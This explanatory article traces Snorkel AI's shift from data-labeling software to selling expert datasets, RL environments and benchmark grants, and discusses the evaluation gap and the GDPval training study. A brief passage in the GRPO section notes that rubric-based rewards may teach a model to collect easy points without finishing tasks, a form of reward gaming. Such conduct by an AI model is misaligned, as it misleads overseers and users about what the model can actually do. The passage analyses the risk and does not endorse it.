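Snorkel said its number of customers at least doubled in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by March 2023 nearly all of Snorkel's early sales talks had stopped, according to Greylock. Many companies put off outside suppliers while they rewrote their AI strategies and built quick chatbot demonstrations. Others thought they no longer needed training data of their own. "People thought it was magic," Ratner said, and he remembered them asking, "Why do I need to do data development?" They expected ChatGPT to do the task itself or to create the data for training another model.

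The customers had a point, because a model that can sort documents from a written instruction doesn't first need thousands of labeled examples. If a company wants to train a smaller model, a large one can supply the labels, as PaLM did in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, a paper Ratner co-wrote that appeared that May.

Ratner replied that however smart a model becomes, it has no access to a company's private data, objectives and standards. This is true, but a company can put much of that information in the prompt. To show that customers still needed Snorkel, he also had to show that prompts weren't enough.

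Ratner gave the example of a large pharmaceutical company that wanted to classify and extract information from clinical trial documents. With GPT-4 and carefully written prompts, it got about 66 percent accuracy. After a couple of hours of labeling in Snorkel Flow, it trained much smaller models, one of them hundreds of thousands of times smaller by Ratner's estimate, and accuracy rose to the low nineties. These figures again come from Snorkel AI itself and cover one task for an unnamed customer. They support the claim that prompting GPT-4 wasn't enough for some specialized work in 2023, but they don't show whether the same holds for later models. Ratner himself said that large models already solved some tasks without further training.

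Snorkel also began to use large language models. Snorkel Flow could treat a prompt to one as another labeling function and weigh its answers against those of the other functions. In 2023 the company announced Snorkel Foundry, for choosing and filtering the data for a model's initial training, and GenFlow, for adapting models to jobs such as chat and summarizing. Ratner predicted that one or two closed models might continue to dominate general chatbots, but that businesses would prefer open models, which they could tune on private data without giving that data to a supplier.

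Sales recovered in late 2023, according to Greylock, an investor with a partner on Snorkel's board. Greylock reported that Snorkel's fourth-quarter bookings exceeded those "in its nearly four years as a company", which could mean that the quarter was the best so far or that it exceeded all earlier quarters combined. Greylock gave no dollar figure. Snorkel was still mainly selling software then and moved to selling datasets later.

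## Selling datasets and funding benchmarks, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Snorkel AI went from mainly selling software for making training data to making and selling the data itself. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, also reported a move into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task without being given the answer and learns from the score its attempt receives.

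In May 2025, Snorkel AI launched a tool for testing specialized AI systems and a service that supplies data made by experts. Ratner said in the company's announcement that "specialized enterprise agents aren't ready for production in most settings" and that businesses needed expert data to make them ready. The same month, Snorkel AI announced a $100 million funding round led by Addition. The round valued the company at $1.3 billion and brought the total it had raised to $237 million.

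Data companies used to build networks of hundreds of thousands of people for labeling tasks such as saying whether a traffic light was red or green. "That era is done," Ratner told Chain of Thought in April 2026. He said AI developers now need help from experts in law, finance, coding or even woodworking, on tasks that may take them 10 or 15 hours. Snorkel still builds custom agents for other businesses. In Microsoft's *How Snorkel AI helps enterprises build AI agents they can trust* (2026), Ratner advised founders to stay close to real users, as he and his co-founders had with their first customers.

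### One coding task, from author to delivery

Suppose a lab wants its coding agent to get better at hospital software. An engineer who knows such systems writes a task in which the agent has to find out why patients sometimes get double-booked and fix the problem. Snorkel builds a reinforcement learning environment for the task, here a simulation of a developer's workstation with the booking program's code, a test database and the staff's bug reports. The engineer also writes a reference solution and a rubric, the list of criteria for grading an attempt. Real rubrics can run to several pages. A short one might assign five points for preventing two people from booking the same slot, three for keeping booking fast and two for keeping patients' names out of the error log.

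An agent stops the double bookings by locking the whole calendar whenever anyone makes an appointment. One reviewer tries a booking, sees it finish in under a second and gives all ten points. Another simulates 50 people booking at once, waits nine seconds and takes off the three points for speed. Both scores are valid because the rubric didn't specify how many people would be booking. According to Deutscher, such disagreements usually point to an inconsistency in the criteria, and Snorkel uses them to improve its rubrics. The engineer changes the criterion to "under a second with 50 people booking at once", and both reviewers now give seven points. In data programming, disagreements between labeling functions helped the software decide which functions to trust, while here they help the engineer fix the criterion.

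The task also has to be hard enough. Ratner said that most of Snorkel's data is valuable only if it exposes something the models can't do, and that customers sometimes pay only for such data. The booking program task is worth little if today's agents fix the program on the first attempt. If they struggle, the lab receives the task, environment, reference solution and rubric, along with a verifier, the person or program that grades the work. Ratner estimates that review takes 40 to 50 percent of the time spent on such a package, and he regards it as a form of labeling.

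Some companies sell only environments and argue that data no longer matters. Ratner calls this a false dichotomy, because a good task depends on its environment and vice versa. His argument suits Snorkel, which sells both, but the hospital example supports it, because that task works only if the code contains the bug and reviewers can simulate 50 users.

He also argues that neither people nor automation can do the work alone. Even experts often guess wrongly where a model will fail, so hiring more of them isn't enough. But a model can't fill gaps in its own knowledge by writing its own training data, just as someone who knows nothing about Sumerian theology couldn't write a good curriculum on it. Ratner makes an exception for distillation, because the training data then comes from a larger model.

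The comparison with Sumerian theology is less convincing when a computer can check the answers. A coding agent can attempt a task that another program wrote, run the tests and learn from the result. The new information then comes from the tests, perhaps with little help from an expert. Ratner's argument is stronger for legal reports and business plans, which a computer can't check simply by running them.

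### Revenue and the September 2026 round

In September 2026 Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Insight Partners and S32 led the round, and Alphabet's venture fund GV took part. Snorkel will use the money to expand what it calls its agentic data factory, according to Evertiq's *Snorkel raises $350 million to scale data factory for frontier AI* (2026).

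In a blog post that week, quoted by Deutscher, Ratner wrote that Snorkel had grown more than 18-fold since launching its new data service "nearly a year ago". Its annualized revenue had just passed $375 million. These figures imply a starting point of about $20 million. The start date is less clear because the company had announced an expert data service 16 months earlier, in May 2025. He may have been counting from when it began selling to the labs in earnest.

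The $375 million was recent revenue scaled up to a year, not what Snorkel had earned over the previous 12 months. It also excludes costs, which are probably much higher for a business that relies on tens of thousands of experts than for a software company. In April Ratner had mocked start-ups that sell an environment to ten labs, "annualize the number" and then seek funding. Still, the growth made the new valuation easier to justify than the old one. Investors paid about 9 times annualized revenue in 2026, while the $1.3 billion valuation of May 2025 was some 60 times the $20 million starting point.

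### The evaluation gap

Ratner's main public argument in 2026 was that developers have become better at building AI agents than at measuring what those agents can do. He calls this the evaluation gap. A hospital or law firm can't responsibly use an agent without knowing where it fails, and a developer can't fix failures that nobody has measured. The gap matters little to someone trying out an agent at home, as long as the agent can't access anything important. Guessing where an agent will fail is risky, because a task's difficulty for people is often a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Models now win mathematics and coding competitions, yet may fail at a duller job with messier instructions.

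Ratner divided the gap into three dimensions. The first is environment complexity, meaning how much an agent has to take into account. A competition problem may fit in two sentences, while a software engineer at a company has to deal with several large codebases, internal tools, open requests and messages from colleagues who want different things.

The second is the autonomy horizon, or how many steps the agent must take by itself, perhaps while the goal changes. Vincent Sunn Chen, a member of Snorkel's founding team, gave an example in Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that spends weeks setting up a new business customer may make a poor choice early on that causes no trouble until launch. Small error rates add up over such a period. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of finishing 100 steps without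 a mistake:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent's success therefore depends heavily on whether it can correct its own mistakes. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026), Snorkel's evaluation of two Anthropic models, reported that the newer one recovered from 77 of 90 mistakes. At that rate, the agent in the example would have about an 87 percent chance of finishing with no uncorrected error. A test made up of separate questions can't measure how well an agent corrects itself.

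Output complexity is the third dimension. A grader can use an answer key to check a mathematics question whose answer is a single number. For a 30-page legal report with 50 citations, the grader has to check the citations, the reasoning and whether the report answers the client's question. Snorkel worked with Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, on tasks of this kind for Harvey's BigLaw Bench benchmark.

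Ratner presented the gap as a hypothesis, one that favors his business because Snorkel sells what would close it. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, offers some independent support. It examined 60 benchmarks that major developers use and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. But this doesn't show that poor measurement is what keeps businesses from using agents, because a business won't use an agent that can't do the job, however well it is measured.

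### Open Benchmarks Grants

In February 2026 Snorkel committed $3 million to a program called Open Benchmarks Grants, for teams that build public tests of AI. Hugging Face, Together AI, PyTorch and three other partners contributed advice and credits for their platforms. Ratner said the company wanted to increase the amount within the year. By July, Snorkel AI (2026) had received hundreds of applications and presented the first six projects:

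| Project | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench | Harder and more varied tasks than those in Terminal-Bench |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks in 55 sub-industries |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long tasks on websites and in desktop programs |
| Continual Learning Bench | Whether agents improve over a series of tasks |
| SlopCode Bench | How far code quality falls as agents keep changing their own code |
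| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work through typed commands, with 28 tasks corrected from the previous version |

By late 2026 Snorkel had expanded the program tenfold, to $30 million, and added fellowships and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

These sums are not all cash, since winners may also receive help from Snorkel's researchers and credits for its expert data. Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* (2026) described the original commitment by its estimated value. The non-cash help can be useful, because a benchmark team may need experts, such as a hundred lawyers, more than money. But the value of the credits depends on the price Snorkel sets for its own services.

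### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* is probably the largest of the six projects by number of experts. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that AI does very well on benchmarks, but many professions have seen little economic benefit from it. They attribute this gap largely to the benchmarks, which rarely measure long stretches of real, valuable work. Two Snorkel employees, Chen and Amanda Dsouza, contributed to the paper.

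More than 300 professionals supplied and checked the tasks, which numbered over 1,500 by July 2026, with a target of 5,000. The tasks cover non-physical work, and each must have a verifiable outcome. In June, leading models fully passed an average of less than 1 percent of the tasks in the hardest tier, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), a report on a talk by two of the researchers.

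That score is less damning than it looks, because the hardest tier is meant to be difficult and counting only full passes gives no credit for nearly finished work. It also predates Fable 5.2, which passed 71 percent of Snorkel's own coding tasks on a single attempt, against 53 percent for its predecessor. But the low score is hard to reconcile with the paper's diagnosis. If agents fail at almost all of the hardest professional work, businesses have a good reason not to hand it over, and better tests would only confirm that reason.

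### The GDPval study

In November 2026 Snorkel published a test of what its data adds. Its researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, on 1,105 tasks from GDPval+, a dataset the company sells. They tested it on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released from its GDPval benchmark. *GDPval* (2025) describes the full set of 1,320 tasks, which are based on real work by professionals in 44 occupations. Training raised the share of tasks the model passed on a single attempt from 31.9 percent to 40.7 percent, equivalent to about 19 more of the 220 tasks.

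Training took about 102,000 attempts, or some 92 per task. The method was a form of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The algorithm compares each attempt's score r with the others in its group:

A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every attempt fails and scores zero, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. A model that passes a task one time in 20 will fail all eight of its attempts about two thirds of the time. Giving points for each item on a rubric separates the better failures from the worse ones, but it may also teach the model to collect easy points without finishing the task.

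Snorkel AI credited the improvement to the combination of expert-built training data and what appears to be a modified algorithm, which the company calls "binary-gated" GRPO. The gain of nearly nine points therefore doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. To isolate the data's effect, the researchers would have to train the same model in the same way on tasks from a cheaper source, such as another AI model.

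The training and test tasks are also similar. Snorkel AI's *GDPval+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks* covers more than 100 occupations and draws on the same US government classification of jobs as GDPval. Ruling out accidental copying requires an audit like the one in *GraphForge* (2026), a similar training study. *GraphForge* compared 39,201 training files with GDPval's 260 and found none in common, and its training data covered only 13 of GDPval's 44 occupations. Without such a comparison, it remains possible that some of Snorkel's gain comes from familiarity with the kind of task.

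Snorkel also reported that the trained model's work beat human experts' work in 44.0 percent of comparisons, up from 36.4 percent. An AI model judged these comparisons, whereas OpenAI's original study used human experts. The results are decent evidence that the data can help a small model with professional tasks, but weaker evidence that it can help the largest models, which Snorkel's biggest customers train. Those models do have room to improve on this kind of work. Fable 5.1 passed only 15.8 percent of the GDPval+ tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 15.0 percent.

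A new set of tasks could test the claim further. Snorkel wrote 83 of them, in 36 occupations that GDPval leaves out, for a dataset that Ré's Hazy Research group and another Stanford lab are preparing to release. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that the median task takes an expert 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval. Tasks from another source would be a better test, though, because Snorkel wrote these too.

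### Training to the test

A lab that knows a benchmark's format can buy or make thousands of similar tasks, train a model on them and raise its score without making it much better at anything else. Researchers call this "benchmaxxing". Chen conceded in February that this risk was real. In April, Ratner argued that overusing a tool doesn't make it worthless, and that developers should combine public benchmarks with private ones and with tests for each use.

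Private tests are a weaker safeguard than this reply suggests. The EvalEval Coalition found that benchmarks with hidden questions became saturated about as much as public ones, because hiding the questions gave no protection once developers knew what kind to expect. Saturation doesn't prove that developers trained to the test, since scores also bunch together when all the models have really improved, but it does mean that secrecy alone can't keep a benchmark useful.

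Ratner's other suggestion is more convincing. A hospital that tests an agent on its own booking system learns whether the agent works there, regardless of what the agent was trained on. Snorkel is poorly placed to complain about benchmaxxing, because a lab that wants a higher score on GDPval is an obvious buyer for a dataset named GDPval+. The data may also teach the model to do useful work, but a higher score doesn't show whether the model has improved at that work or only at the benchmark.

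### Who chooses the benchmarks

Snorkel sells data to nearly all the major labs while funding tests of their models, and it earns more when those tests reveal weaknesses. In response, the company has a steering committee of six researchers and engineers review the proposals. In *Funding the next wave of frontier benchmarks*, Snorkel says the members bring independent academic judgment and that it "does not direct their decisions".

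The committee is not fully independent of Snorkel AI. Ré co-founded the company. The grants page lists Frederic Sala only as a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, but Snorkel AI elsewhere names him as its chief scientist. The company's research page lists all six members under "Technical advisors and distinguished affiliates". SlopCode Bench, one of the first six projects, came from Sala's lab. Marketing is also part of the program. Snorkel AI advertised for someone to run the grants' "go-to-market motion" and help use feedback from that work to shape the program's direction.

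None of this shows that anyone has rigged a benchmark. The winners must publish their work openly, so a lab that thinks a task is unfair can inspect it and object, and the 28 corrections to Terminal-Bench show that developers fix faulty tasks. Bias is more likely in the choice of what to fund. Tests of long professional tasks with complicated rubrics create demand for the data Snorkel sells, and publishing the tasks doesn't reveal the proposals the committee turned down. A committee without company insiders, and a published list of members who recused themselves from each decision, would answer most of the objection.

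### Safety and regulation

Ratner discussed safety in the April interview as a matter of reliability: "If you can't measure, you can't improve, right? And you can't deploy safely." He did not discuss regulation there, or extreme risks such as people losing control of AI.

Deutscher, citing a Reuters report, wrote that Snorkel planned to spend some of the money from its September round on AI safety initiatives, open-source benchmarks and hiring more engineers. The red-teaming in the expanded grants program is probably part of the safety work. Chen had also called for benchmarks that test whether an agent expresses uncertainty and whether it stops, refuses or asks a person for help when it should.

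The first six projects mostly measure how well agents do their work. Such tests can make AI safer to use by showing a hospital where an agent fails, which may help it decide against using that agent. They also give developers a target, which may help labs build more capable agents. Chen wrote that the best benchmarks "define entire new vectors of AI development".
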